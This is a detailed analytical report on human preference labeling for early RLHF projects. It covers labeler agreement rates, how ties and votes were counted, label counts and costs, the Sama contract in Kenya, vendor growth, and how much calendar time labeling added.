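The appendix is probably right that 38% and 46% are rates of agreement between labelers. It lists every pairing with its margin of error, and the margins for those two figures are only two percentage points, compared with five for every figure that involves a researcher. Agreement between labelers should have smaller margins, because five labelers answered 5% of all the items sent to Scale, while the researchers labeled only 100 of those.

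The choice of version matters because the appendix contains a warning missing from the main text. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with researchers. If labelers had been trying to apply the researchers' standard and making random mistakes, they should have agreed more often with researchers, since a labeler and a researcher would make up a pair with one error-prone person instead of two.

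If everyone shared one standard, made mistakes independently, and found all the items equally hard, the chance-corrected agreement between two people would be the product of their individual accuracies, corrected in the same way. The researcher-labeler figure would then be the square root of the researcher-researcher and labeler-labeler figures multiplied together. For happy continuations, the square root of 0.49 × 0.17 is 0.29, which corresponds to 47% agreement, close to the observed 44%. For Reddit summaries, the square root of 0.48 × 0.28 is 0.37, or about 52%, but the observed rate was only 38%. The anomaly is therefore about 14 points, more than twice the combined margin of error.

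The labelers therefore seem to have shared a standard for summaries that the researchers did not share. The researchers suspected that labelers were taking a shortcut by choosing whichever summary copied the source, which would produce this pattern. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 100 items contained only outputs from the original GPT-2, which seldom copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues made this check after collecting the data, too late to retrain the labelers.

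### Ties and exclusions

When measuring agreement between two people, Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person preferred an output and the other was indifferent.

Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of outputs. They pick the same output in 60 pairs and opposite outputs in 20, and in the remaining 20 only one of them has a preference. The agreement rate is 75% (60 of 80) if those last 20 pairs are left out, 70% if each counts as half an agreement, and 60% if they count as disagreements.

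Published results vary by at least this much:

- An earlier study cited in *MindTailor* (2026) found that people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.
- In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), specially trained in-house labelers and outside labelers gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 items. Setting aside verdicts of "same" raised this to 77%. The two groups made opposite choices on only 4.5% of the items.
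- Human judges of research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, yet they contradicted each other only 10% of the time.

The WebGPT figures would therefore probably rise under the 2020 rule. Nakano and colleagues don't report how often only one person was neutral, but if it happened on 10% of comparisons, leaving those out would raise researcher-labeler agreement from 74% to 77%, the same as the highest figure from 2020.

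OpenAI's published account of InstructGPT does not specify how ties were counted in its agreement rates. It says labelers were to skip prompts when the task was very unclear, which would have removed some of the prompts they were most likely to disagree on. It also reports no overall rate of agreement between labelers and researchers, so it offers no direct evidence that the labelers had learned what the researchers wanted.

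Anthropic's researchers discarded comparisons in which the labeler expressed only the weakest available preference. Removing these close calls should have raised agreement, which makes the 63% look worse. But their reward model was several points less accurate on this sample than on their full test set, which supports their suspicion that the sample was unusually hard. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.26, about half the level at OpenAI in 2020, but part of that difference comes from the sample.

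### Easy pairs, hard pairs and discussion

The 2020 researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on their hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time on their easiest, where one summary came from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries and the other from the Reddit poster. Corrected for the 50% agreement expected by chance, the two rates are 0.30 and 0.60, so the choice of pairs alone can double the corrected rate.

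A 65% agreement rate is further from guessing than it sounds, because a mistake by either person can cause a disagreement. If each researcher independently picks the better summary 77% of the time, both pick it on 59% of comparisons and both miss it on 5%, which gives about 65% agreement after rounding. For 80% agreement, each has to be right about 89% of the time.

The researchers agreed on 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, or 0.90 after correcting for chance. People who have missed a false detail will usually change their judgment when a colleague points to the sentence that contradicts it, but someone who values brevity more than coverage has no such error to correct and has to be persuaded. The high rate after discussion suggests that few of the researchers' disagreements came from preferences they were unwilling to give up. But they were colleagues on a common project, and the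 figure covers only comparisons they had discussed, so it doesn't establish that they would agree on the next batch.

### What three votes add

Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons to test whether voting helped. On these comparisons, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time.

Suppose the researcher is always right, and each of three labelers is right 72% of the time, independently of the others. All three would be right on 0.72³, or 37%, of comparisons, and exactly two would be right on 3 × 0.72² × 0.28, or 44%. The majority would therefore be right about 81% of the time, four percentage points more than Stiennon and colleagues observed.

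Shared errors could account for the missing four points. Three labelers who always made the same mistakes would stay at 72% after voting. If they made the same mistakes on some comparisons and independent ones on others, the result would fall between 72% and 81%.

However, the calculation assumes that the researcher is always right. If researchers and labelers are instead equally accurate, each must be right about 83% of the time for two of them to agree 72% of the time. The majority of three labelers is then right on 92% of comparisons, but it agrees with the researcher on only 78%, because it often disagrees when the researcher is wrong. That result assumes no shared errors and is within a percentage point of the observed figure.

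Differences in difficulty between comparisons could also produce the shortfall. If the researcher is always right, as before, and labelers are right 90% of the time on half the comparisons and 54% on the other half, the labelers' average is still 72%. Voting raises their accuracy to 97% on the easy half but only to 56% on the hard half, so the overall result is 77%.

Real differences of opinion work in a similar way. If 54% of labelers prefer a more detailed summary and 46% prefer a shorter one, adding votes makes the detailed one more likely to win the majority, but it doesn't make a researcher who likes short summaries any more likely to agree. The 77% figure therefore can't be used to separate disagreement due to carelessness from disagreement due to taste. However, the labelers can't have shared every mistake, since voting would then have gained nothing.

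Gaining those five points would have meant labeling only a third as many comparisons, so the researchers usually did without the extra votes.

### High agreement can come from a shared shortcut

If every labeler picked the longer of two summaries without reading either, they would agree 100% of the time, but the data would be useless for judging summary quality.

The 2020 researchers guarded against this by checking labelers' choices against their own and having labelers interpret each summary before seeing the post. They also tested afterwards whether the trained models were merely writing longer text or copying more.

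This is a good defense against shortcuts that only the labelers use. It is weaker against habits that researchers share, since both groups would then make the same choice for the same bad reason. Length is a plausible example. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for it, labelers' preference for the best model's summaries over the Reddit posters' own fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. If the researchers also leaned toward longer summaries, agreement rates alone would not have revealed this effect, and finding it took a separate analysis by people who already suspected that length mattered.

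The researchers had also selected and trained labelers to agree with them, which partly explains the high rate. This was acceptable for their purpose, because they had defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". The 77% figure shows that they had largely passed on those judgments, but not whether other readers would share them.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

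If 60 of 100 labelers always preferred short answers, the other 40 always preferred long ones, and nobody made mistakes, two labelers chosen at random would agree on about 52% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike people who were guessing, though, each labeler would make all the same choices if asked again.

Asking people to judge the same pairs again is one way to tell taste from noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own past questions, then judged 75 of the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so the figures somewhat understate consistency, and ten people are a small sample. But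 if people match their own earlier choices only about two-thirds of the time, a good part of the disagreement between two people can arise without any lasting difference in taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no preference. In one dataset, the same person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone gave identical material clearly different scores. In 57% of these, the text offered no real basis for a preference. In another 32%, people seemed to form a view on the spot, based on what they noticed first. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

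These percentages describe cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they are weak evidence of how common such answers are overall. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. But their results are evidence against the assumption that inconsistency always averages out. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Adding more raters of both kinds would not remove that difference.

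Other researchers consider most disagreements meaningful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several labelers judged every pair. Setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, labelers favored different outputs on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In a sample of the disagreements, differences in length played a part in 38% and 44%, errors in the outputs in only 14% and 24%, and unclear prompts in about a fifth. For instance, when a user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust database, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited, and either could be what the user wanted.

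The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Two outputs can differ in length without length being the reason for a labeler's choice, and a labeler who chose the short answer one day might choose the long one another day. Identifying the causes also required judgment. When three of the researchers classified the same new examples, their kappa was just under 0.6.

Disagreement can harm training, which is one argument for treating it as noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting, and that clear, verified preferences produced much better models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's published data are noisy.

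That estimate is hard to accept if "noisy" means randomly wrong. With 39% of labels flipped at random, even a perfect reward model could predict only 61% of them. Anthropic's reward model predicted 67% to 74% of labelers' choices on its helpfulness data. Unless nearly all the noise was in the data on harmful replies, many of the flagged labels must follow a pattern a model can learn from the text. That pattern could be a widespread preference or mistake, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between the two.

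The dispute affects what a laboratory should do with a split vote. In theory, the standard reward-model formula gives the two outputs nearly equal rewards when labelers are split. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models, even when trained on every individual vote, favored one output in contested pairs about as strongly as in pairs where labelers agreed. A language model trained on such rewards learns to satisfy one group. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each output, and these models were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the proportion of votes for each output instead of only the winner.

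Ivey's *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that tries to separate meaningful disagreement from noise. It uses labelers' backgrounds to find disagreements that follow group lines, which it keeps, and it discards answers that fit no pattern. On artificial data, where the correct result was known, it recovered the groups' real views better than ordinary methods of combining votes. But it depends on knowing which backgrounds matter, and a preference for short answers may have nothing to do with nationality or age. Preserving different views in the data also achieves little if a developer later trains the model toward a single answer, a risk that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises about methods meant to respect diversity.

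The projects of 2019 to 2022 mostly collected one label per comparison, which left little data for analyzing disagreement. A labeler who judged 100 pairs a week could have judged five of them again the following week. This would have added 5% more work and shown researchers how much of the disagreement between labelers came from people who were inconsistent in their own judgments.

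## How many labels were made, how fast and at what cost

OpenAI's published label counts are hard to compare because a label was a choice among four outputs in 2019, a choice between two in 2020, and a ranking of up to nine for InstructGPT.

### Counting in pairs

A choice between two outputs gives one pair, with a winner and a loser. A choice of the best among four gives three pairs, because the winner beats each of the others, but it leaves the order of the losers unknown. A full ranking of four gives six pairs. The table converts the labels behind each reward model into pairs, before anyone removes ties:

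| Project | What one label is | Labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, each style task | Best of four continuations | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| OpenAI 2019, each summary task | Best of four summaries | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| OpenAI 2020, Reddit summaries | Better of two summaries | 64,832 | 64,832 |
| InstructGPT | Ranking of four to nine outputs | 33,207 | 199,242 to 1,195,452 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Better, or more harmful, of two replies | About 162,000 | About 162,000 |
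| DeepMind, GopherCite | Better of two answers | 33,242 | 33,242 |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | Best of several replies, usually four | 49,861 | Up to roughly 150,000 |

Google's LaMDA doesn't fit in the table because its labelers rated one reply at a time.

Measured in pairs, each summary task in 2019 had nearly three times as much data as the 2020 project, yet the 2019 models mostly copied sentences from their sources. A shortage of labels probably didn't cause this problem, and Ziegler and colleagues blamed label quality. The 2020 models were also larger, which explains some of the improvement.

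The published totals also differ from the amount of work people did. The 2019 totals include five labels for each of 5% of the items, so every 100 items produced 120 labels, and 60,000 labels covered about 50,000 items. But the totals leave out the tests of finished models. For each comparison of two summarization models, three people judged summaries of 1,024 articles, making 3,072 judgments. The researchers ran 22 such comparisons across the two datasets, which took about 67,600 judgments, more than they used to train any one model.

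InstructGPT's labelers also ranked outputs for 17,887 prompts that the researchers kept for checking the reward model, over half as many as they used to train it. The labelers wrote answers for the 12,725 demonstrations in the training set, but this took less writing than 12,725 separate demonstrations would have. For most of them, a labeler wrote an instruction with several worked examples, and Ouyang and colleagues built several training items from it by choosing different examples each time. Half of the answers to labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, about one sentence.

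### How the 2020 dataset grew

Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive generations of reward models, each on everything labelers had compared so far. They list where the summaries in each comparison came from, and adding up the entries shows how the dataset grew:

| Reward model | Total comparisons | Added | Source of most new comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | A first model trained to imitate, and the Reddit posters |
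| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 | A larger model trained to imitate, and the Reddit posters |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 | Summaries that earlier reward models had helped to select or train |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 17,564 | Newer models, nearly half from pairs by a single model after reinforcement learning |

The paper elsewhere gives the final total as 64,832, which is 123 more than the entries add up to. The difference is too small to affect anything here.

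The largest addition came in the second round, when the models were still fairly weak. As a result, 54% of the final dataset consisted of comparisons among the Reddit posters' summaries and those of the first two imitation models. The researchers say they had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to send out and did what seemed best at the time. They think a simpler approach could probably get the same results. A team that already knew what to ask might therefore have needed fewer than the about 65,000 comparisons this exploratory project used.

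### How rankings multiplied the pairs

Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four outputs at a time in 2019 to get more from each reading of the input, and Ouyang and colleagues went further by asking for full rankings. A ranking of K outputs contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs:

| Outputs ranked | Pairs per prompt | Pairs from 33,207 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 199,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 332,070 |
| 7 | 21 | 697,347 |
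| 9 | 36 | 1,195,452 |

Ouyang and colleagues say that the pairs outnumbered the prompts by an order of magnitude. If that means exactly ten times, there were about 330,000 pairs, and labelers typically ranked about five outputs per prompt. Ties reduce the number of pairs somewhat, because the researchers encouraged labelers to tie outputs of similar quality, and a tied pair has no winner for the reward model to learn from. A ranking of five outputs yields ten pairs without ties, nine if two outputs tie, and seven if three tie.

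Stiennon and colleagues thank 36 labelers by name in the 2020 paper, and Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 for InstructGPT. The 2020 comparisons contained about 130,000 summaries, counting repeats, while the InstructGPT rankings contained between 133,000 and 299,000 outputs. A team of about the same size thus read at most 2.3 times as many outputs but produced between 3 and 18 times as many pairs, mostly because the task changed from comparing two summaries to ranking several outputs.

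Pairs from one ranking hold less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because many of them follow from the others. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, A must be above C. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 orders, and identifying one of them takes about 18.5 yes-or-no answers. The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine therefore hold at most about half the information that 36 separate comparisons could. By this measure, the InstructGPT rankings held at most 2.3 to 9.5 times as much information as the 2020 comparisons.

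A single mistake in a ranking can also reverse several pairs. If a labeler overlooks a false statement in one of five answers and ranks that answer first when it should be last, the mistake reverses four of the ten pairs, whereas it would reverse only one if the labeler were comparing two answers at a time.

This overlap explains why the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together. Each output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on the same text eight times in one pass through the data and begin to memorize it. The researchers instead had the model score each of the nine outputs once, calculated all 36 differences between the scores, and made one correction based on their average. The averaging gave a prompt with nine outputs no more weight in training than a prompt with four. In this respect, the dataset was closer to 33,000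 examples than to a million.

### What more labels bought

On the 2019 style tasks, additional labels made almost no difference. Labelers preferred the model trained on 20,000 choices to the one trained on 5,000 by 52% to 48% for happiness and 53% to 47% for descriptiveness. With 2,500 choices, the happiness model still did well, but the descriptiveness model did poorly. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the poor result to luck in the reinforcement learning.

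The 2019 summarization results don't form a consistent pattern:

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 labels against 15,000 | 79% to 21% | 47% to 53% |
| 60,000 labels against 30,000 | 40% to 60% | 62% to 38% |

The model trained with 60,000 labels lost two of its four contests, so more labels did not reliably help. The researchers thought noise between training runs had probably obscured the trend. They saw clearer gains in ROUGE, an automatic score based on shared words, and concluded that more labels helped on both datasets. Their ROUGE averages rise with each increase in labels on Reddit, but on news the model with 15,000 labels has the highest average of the three. The evidence that more labels helped in 2019 is therefore limited to Reddit.

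In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised a model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

Three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, add about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, adding another 3.3 points would take 448,000 more comparisons, while doubling the model size twice would add slightly more without any new labels. But a larger reward model costs more to run and can be harder to train. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters because they found that training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

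A gain of one point also matters more than it may seem, because labelers often disagree and no model can come close to predicting 100% of their choices. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. The 2020 test varied only how many comparisons the reward model learned from, so it didn't measure the value of labeling a new model's outputs, which was the purpose of the later rounds. Anthropic's experiment with old and mixed data is better evidence of that value.

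Labels for one task could also be useful for another. The researchers paid for no news comparisons to train the 2020 reward model, which learned only from Reddit summaries. It still matched labelers' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers matched each other (66.9%).

### Hours and computing

Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours." If that means between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, each comparison took about two to nine minutes on average. That range is plausible, since labelers wrote notes before reading each post.

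The researchers don't say what hourly wage they paid. At an assumed $15 an hour, wages for the training set would have come to between $30,000 and $150,000, not counting vendors' fees and the researchers' own time. Reinforcement learning for their largest model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

The cost of labels also limited which experiments the researchers could run. They would have liked labelers to spend as much time writing high-quality demonstrations as they spent on comparisons, and then to train a model to imitate those demonstrations, but they didn't because it was, in their view, prohibitively expensive. Their results therefore show that training on comparisons beat imitating summaries that Reddit users had already written, but do not show whether it would have beaten imitating summaries by well-trained labelers.

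For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compare the cost with that of pretraining GPT-3. They measure computing in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day:

| Training stage, largest model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

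"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, together cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent to train GPT-3. The percentages in the table cover only the computing for the final model, so they don't show how large that fraction was. Labeling may well have cost more than reinforcement learning.

The researchers concluded that spending more on training with human feedback was a better investment than building a larger model, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted. Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, which supports this conclusion. However, it applies only to additional spending, because every InstructGPT model started from a pretrained model that OpenAI had already paid for.

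### Sama's workers in Kenya

The best-documented wages from this period are for labeling toxic text, not for preference labeling. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, reported that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to the vendor Sama in November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to train a program that detects toxic text, then built it into ChatGPT as a filter. OpenAI said the work also helped it remove such text from training data.

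Sama's workers labeled passages by the kind of harm they contained. They did not rank a model's outputs, and their labels did not train InstructGPT's reward model, so their wages can't be used to estimate what OpenAI paid the labelers it found through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues don't report what those labelers were paid.

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total, at $12.50 an hour. That would buy 16,000 hours of work. Sama disputes several of the details:

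| | TIME's documents and interviews | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

Perrigo saw payslips and internal documents, so his pay figures are well supported. Sama said that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors, but did not say which jobs paid near the top of its range. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. If OpenAI paid for all nine hours of a shift, each passage cost it $1.61 at the pace Sama reported and between 45 and 75 cents at the pace workers described.

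All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a sexual abuse scene he had read. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, because it was traumatic. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

InstructGPT's labelers also saw disturbing text, but much less often. About 7% of the prompts used to train its reward model had sensitive content, a category that also included political and judgmental text.

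### The vendors' growth since 2022

Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported for Bloomberg that Meta was investing $14.3 billion for 49% of the labeling vendor Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. OpenAI cut ties with Scale within days of the deal. OpenAI said it had already been winding down the work, which met only a small fraction of its data needs, because it wanted more specialized knowledge than Scale could offer. It had increasingly turned to newer vendors such as Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and judge material for AI models.

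Mercor's revenue gives a minimum for the size of the market. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts it at $614 million for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. AI developers supplied about 91% of that, or roughly $560 million. The half-year total is about 3,000 times the value of the Sama contracts. In November 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by the head of Mercor, announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier.

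Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or around $410 million for the half-year. By TIME's figures, Sama's workers took home 11% to 16% of the hourly rate OpenAI paid. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the Sama figure is after tax and the hourly rate also covered offices and managers.

Much of this spending has shifted away from having people choose the better of two outputs. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes demand moving from labels to complete tasks, simulated software in which a model can practice them, and programs that check whether it succeeded. People in the industry quoted prices of around 10,000 yuan, or nearly $1,500, for one full record of someone doing a task. At such prices, buyers have begun to calculate their returns by training models with and without a supplier's data, and they blacklist suppliers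 whose data is poor.

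## How much calendar time the workforce added

No paper found so far on the 2019 to 2022 projects gives a hiring date or says how long a whole dataset took to label. Anthropic comes closest, reporting that it gathered its last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons in about five weeks. Any figure for the total delay is therefore an estimate based on publication dates, interviews, label counts and assumed working speeds.

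The delay has three parts:

- **Setup** is the time a laboratory spends hiring, screening and teaching labelers before they produce usable labels.
- **Labeling** is the time from the first usable label to the last.
- **Rework** is the time a laboratory loses when a poor design produces labels it can't build on, as happened to OpenAI in 2019.

### From the opening of the API to InstructGPT

InstructGPT's starting date is the easiest to establish. OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send text to the model and get text back. Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020) dates the API's private beta to June 2020. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Long Ouyang said that the idea for InstructGPT came up "immediately on the heels of" that release, and his colleague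 Ryan Lowe said that Paul Christiano, who then managed the alignment team, wrote the proposal. In Andresen's article, a team member raises the idea just before OpenAI launches the API. The two accounts probably differ by only a few weeks.

OpenAI announced on January 27, 2022 that InstructGPT models had become the default on the API. It said they had been "in beta on the API for more than a year", so the first version must have come out before late January 2021. Ouyang and colleagues give the date as early 2021, and The Internet of All Things quotes a note from OpenAI that narrows it to January. The first version therefore came out about seven months after the API opened.

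In those months OpenAI had labelers write prompts and demonstrations, trained a model on them and released it to customers. It may also have hired new labelers for this in the same period. Labelers did at least some of the writing after the API opened, because they based some prompts on uses that people had described when applying for access. But the first version learned only from demonstrations, so labelers did not have to compare outputs for it during the seven months. The team also did not have to invent the method, which it had been working on before GPT-3 went on sale.

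| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | OpenAI publishes its GPT-2 experiments with labels from Scale AI |
| June 2020 | The API opens in private beta, and the idea for InstructGPT comes up at about this time |
| September 2020 | OpenAI publishes the Reddit summarization project |
| January 2021 | The first InstructGPT model, trained on demonstrations, enters beta |
| September 2021 | OpenAI publishes the book summarization project |
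| November 2021 | OpenAI removes the waitlist for the API |
| December 2021 | OpenAI publishes WebGPT |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default on the API |

Labelers made most of the comparisons for InstructGPT in the year after its first version. Of the 33,207 prompts for which they ranked outputs to train the reward model, 26,584 (80%) came from customers, mainly people trying out earlier InstructGPT models. Labelers could hardly have ranked outputs for those prompts before January 2021. More labelers would not have made the prompts arrive sooner, because each customer supplied only about five, and OpenAI needed prompts from roughly 5,000 customers while it was still admitting people from a waitlist.

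### Setup: two months in a measured case

The best measurements of setup come from a later project at Peking University. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected judgments of whether answers to provocative questions were safe, and comparisons of which answers were more helpful or less harmful. A vendor, AIJet Data, recruited the labelers. About 200 people took a test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time, and 70 of them were hired full time.

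The researchers checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks, and the vendor urgently asked for several face-to-face meetings. Agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The start was slow even though all of these labelers had passed a demanding test.

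Much of the improvement came from redesigning the labeling task. At first labelers judged safety and ranked the answers in one step, and they often disagreed with the researchers about what made an answer to a harmful question safe. A large part of the early ranking data was unusable. The researchers then split the task in two, so that labelers first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm and then ranked the answers. Ji and colleagues credit this change with a rise in agreement of about 15%. Agreement rose by about 25 points overall, so the redesign accounts for 10 to 15 of them, depending on whether the 15% is relative or in points. The project was therefore held up for a good part of the two months while the researchers worked out how to design the task.

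The case is an imperfect guide to OpenAI. Deciding whether an answer about marijuana law is harmless is harder than picking the better summary of a Reddit post. The labelers also produced data during the two months, so that time included labeling as well as setup. The high final figure probably applies more to the yes-or-no safety questions than to the comparisons. In the larger finished dataset, two labelers comparing answers agreed on which was more helpful only 62% of the time.

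Hiring can stall for more ordinary reasons, such as a spending limit. For *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) needed people to read short stories and write summaries. They posted an open call on Upwork, gave applicants a paid practice task, read the submissions themselves and hired the top third. Then they ran into Upwork's spending limits and had to recruit undergraduates from their own university as a second workforce.

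The assumed setup time for WebGPT and InstructGPT is two weeks in the low case, five in the middle case and nine in the high case. Two weeks is reasonable because Anthropic began collecting data before it had decided which labelers to keep, and nine weeks is the length of the slow start in *BeaverTails*. The assumed setup time for the 2020 summarization project is one week longer in the low case, two in the middle case and three in the high case, because the researchers had to build a labeling website and write their first detailed instructions.

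### Labeling: tasks, minutes and people

The time needed for labeling follows from four numbers:

weeks = (tasks × minutes per task) / (60 × people × hours per person per week)

Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 project had 64,832 comparisons and 36 named labelers. Assuming each comparison took 5 minutes and each labeler worked 20 hours a week, the work came to about 5,400 hours and took 7.5 weeks with all 36 working.

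The same team would need 3 to 14 weeks to work the plausible range of 2,000 to 10,000 hours. The number of people is just as uncertain. The researchers dismissed some labelers and hired others during the project, so fewer than 36 may have been working in any given week. If only 18 worked at a time, the estimate of 7.5 weeks would double to 15.

Anthropic's pace over five weeks provides a rough check on the assumptions for 2020. Its labelers produced about 4,400 helpfulness comparisons a week, while those assumptions imply 8,640. A slower pace is to be expected, since Anthropic had only about 30 regular labelers, who also had to write their side of each conversation and wait for replies. At Anthropic's pace, the 2020 dataset would have taken about 15 weeks.

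For InstructGPT, the main uncertainty is how long a ranking took. The table assumes 40 labelers and covers only the 33,207 rankings in the training set:

| Assumed minutes per ranking | Total hours | Weeks at 20 hours per person | Weeks at 40 hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,767 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5,535 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 11,069 | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 16,604 | 20.8 | 10.4 |

The 17,887 rankings that the researchers kept for checking the reward model add 54% to every figure. Ouyang and colleagues say the labelers worked on the task full time, which supports the figures in the last column, but don't report anyone's hours.

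Five minutes looks too short for most rankings. Before ranking the outputs, a labeler rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, giving up to 12 answers per output. Five outputs could therefore require 60 answers, and a five-minute task would allow 5 seconds for each, with no time for reading. In Wang and colleagues' project, reviewers took 20 to 30 minutes to rank three summaries for each of five questions, mark the errors and write comments, or 4 to 6 minutes per question. Those reviewers already knew the story, but the summaries were long. A published screenshot of the InstructGPT interface shows a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds on page 3 of 11. At that rate all 11 pages would take 20 to 30 minutes, though someone may simply have left the page open while preparing the picture. Ten minutes is a fair middle assumption, and 20 is quite possible.

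The demonstrations took less time. Labelers wrote answers to 12,845 of their own prompts, including those the researchers set aside for validation. At ten minutes per prompt, 40 people working 20 hours a week would have finished in under three weeks. The real figure is lower because many of the prompts came from the same instruction and were not separate tasks.

### When a few people do most of the work

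The formula assumes that everyone works equal hours, which was far from true of WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons and 6,000 demonstrations. Comparisons took about ten minutes on average, so if demonstrations took 15 minutes, the total was about 5,100 hours. Split evenly among 56 people working 20 hours a week, that work would take 4.5 weeks.

But five people supplied about half the data, which comes to roughly 510 hours each. They would have needed almost 13 weeks at 40 hours a week, or 25 weeks at 20.

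Individual comparisons could take far longer than the ten-minute average. On the TalkRL podcast, John Schulman said that a comparison "might've taken like half an hour". This is compatible with the average if he was describing the full procedure, which the researchers required only 10% of the time.

### The cost of the 2019 labels

Scale AI's labelers returned the labels for GPT-2 quickly. If they always had 1,000 requests waiting and each took 30 minutes to come back, they returned about 2,000 labels an hour. At that rate, the 60,000 labels for a summarization model would have taken about 30 hours, and a run that needed 5,000 labels would have taken about 2.5 hours.

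The time was lost afterwards, when the summarization models turned out to be mostly copying and the researchers had to rebuild how they worked with labelers. That rework must have added less than the twelve months that passed between the 2019 and 2020 papers, because other things changed too. Stiennon and colleagues list four differences from the earlier project. Two concern labels, namely labeling in batches and closer agreement with labelers. The other two are much larger models and changes to the training algorithm. The larger models would also have needed new comparisons of their own outputs, even if the 2019 labels had been excellent.

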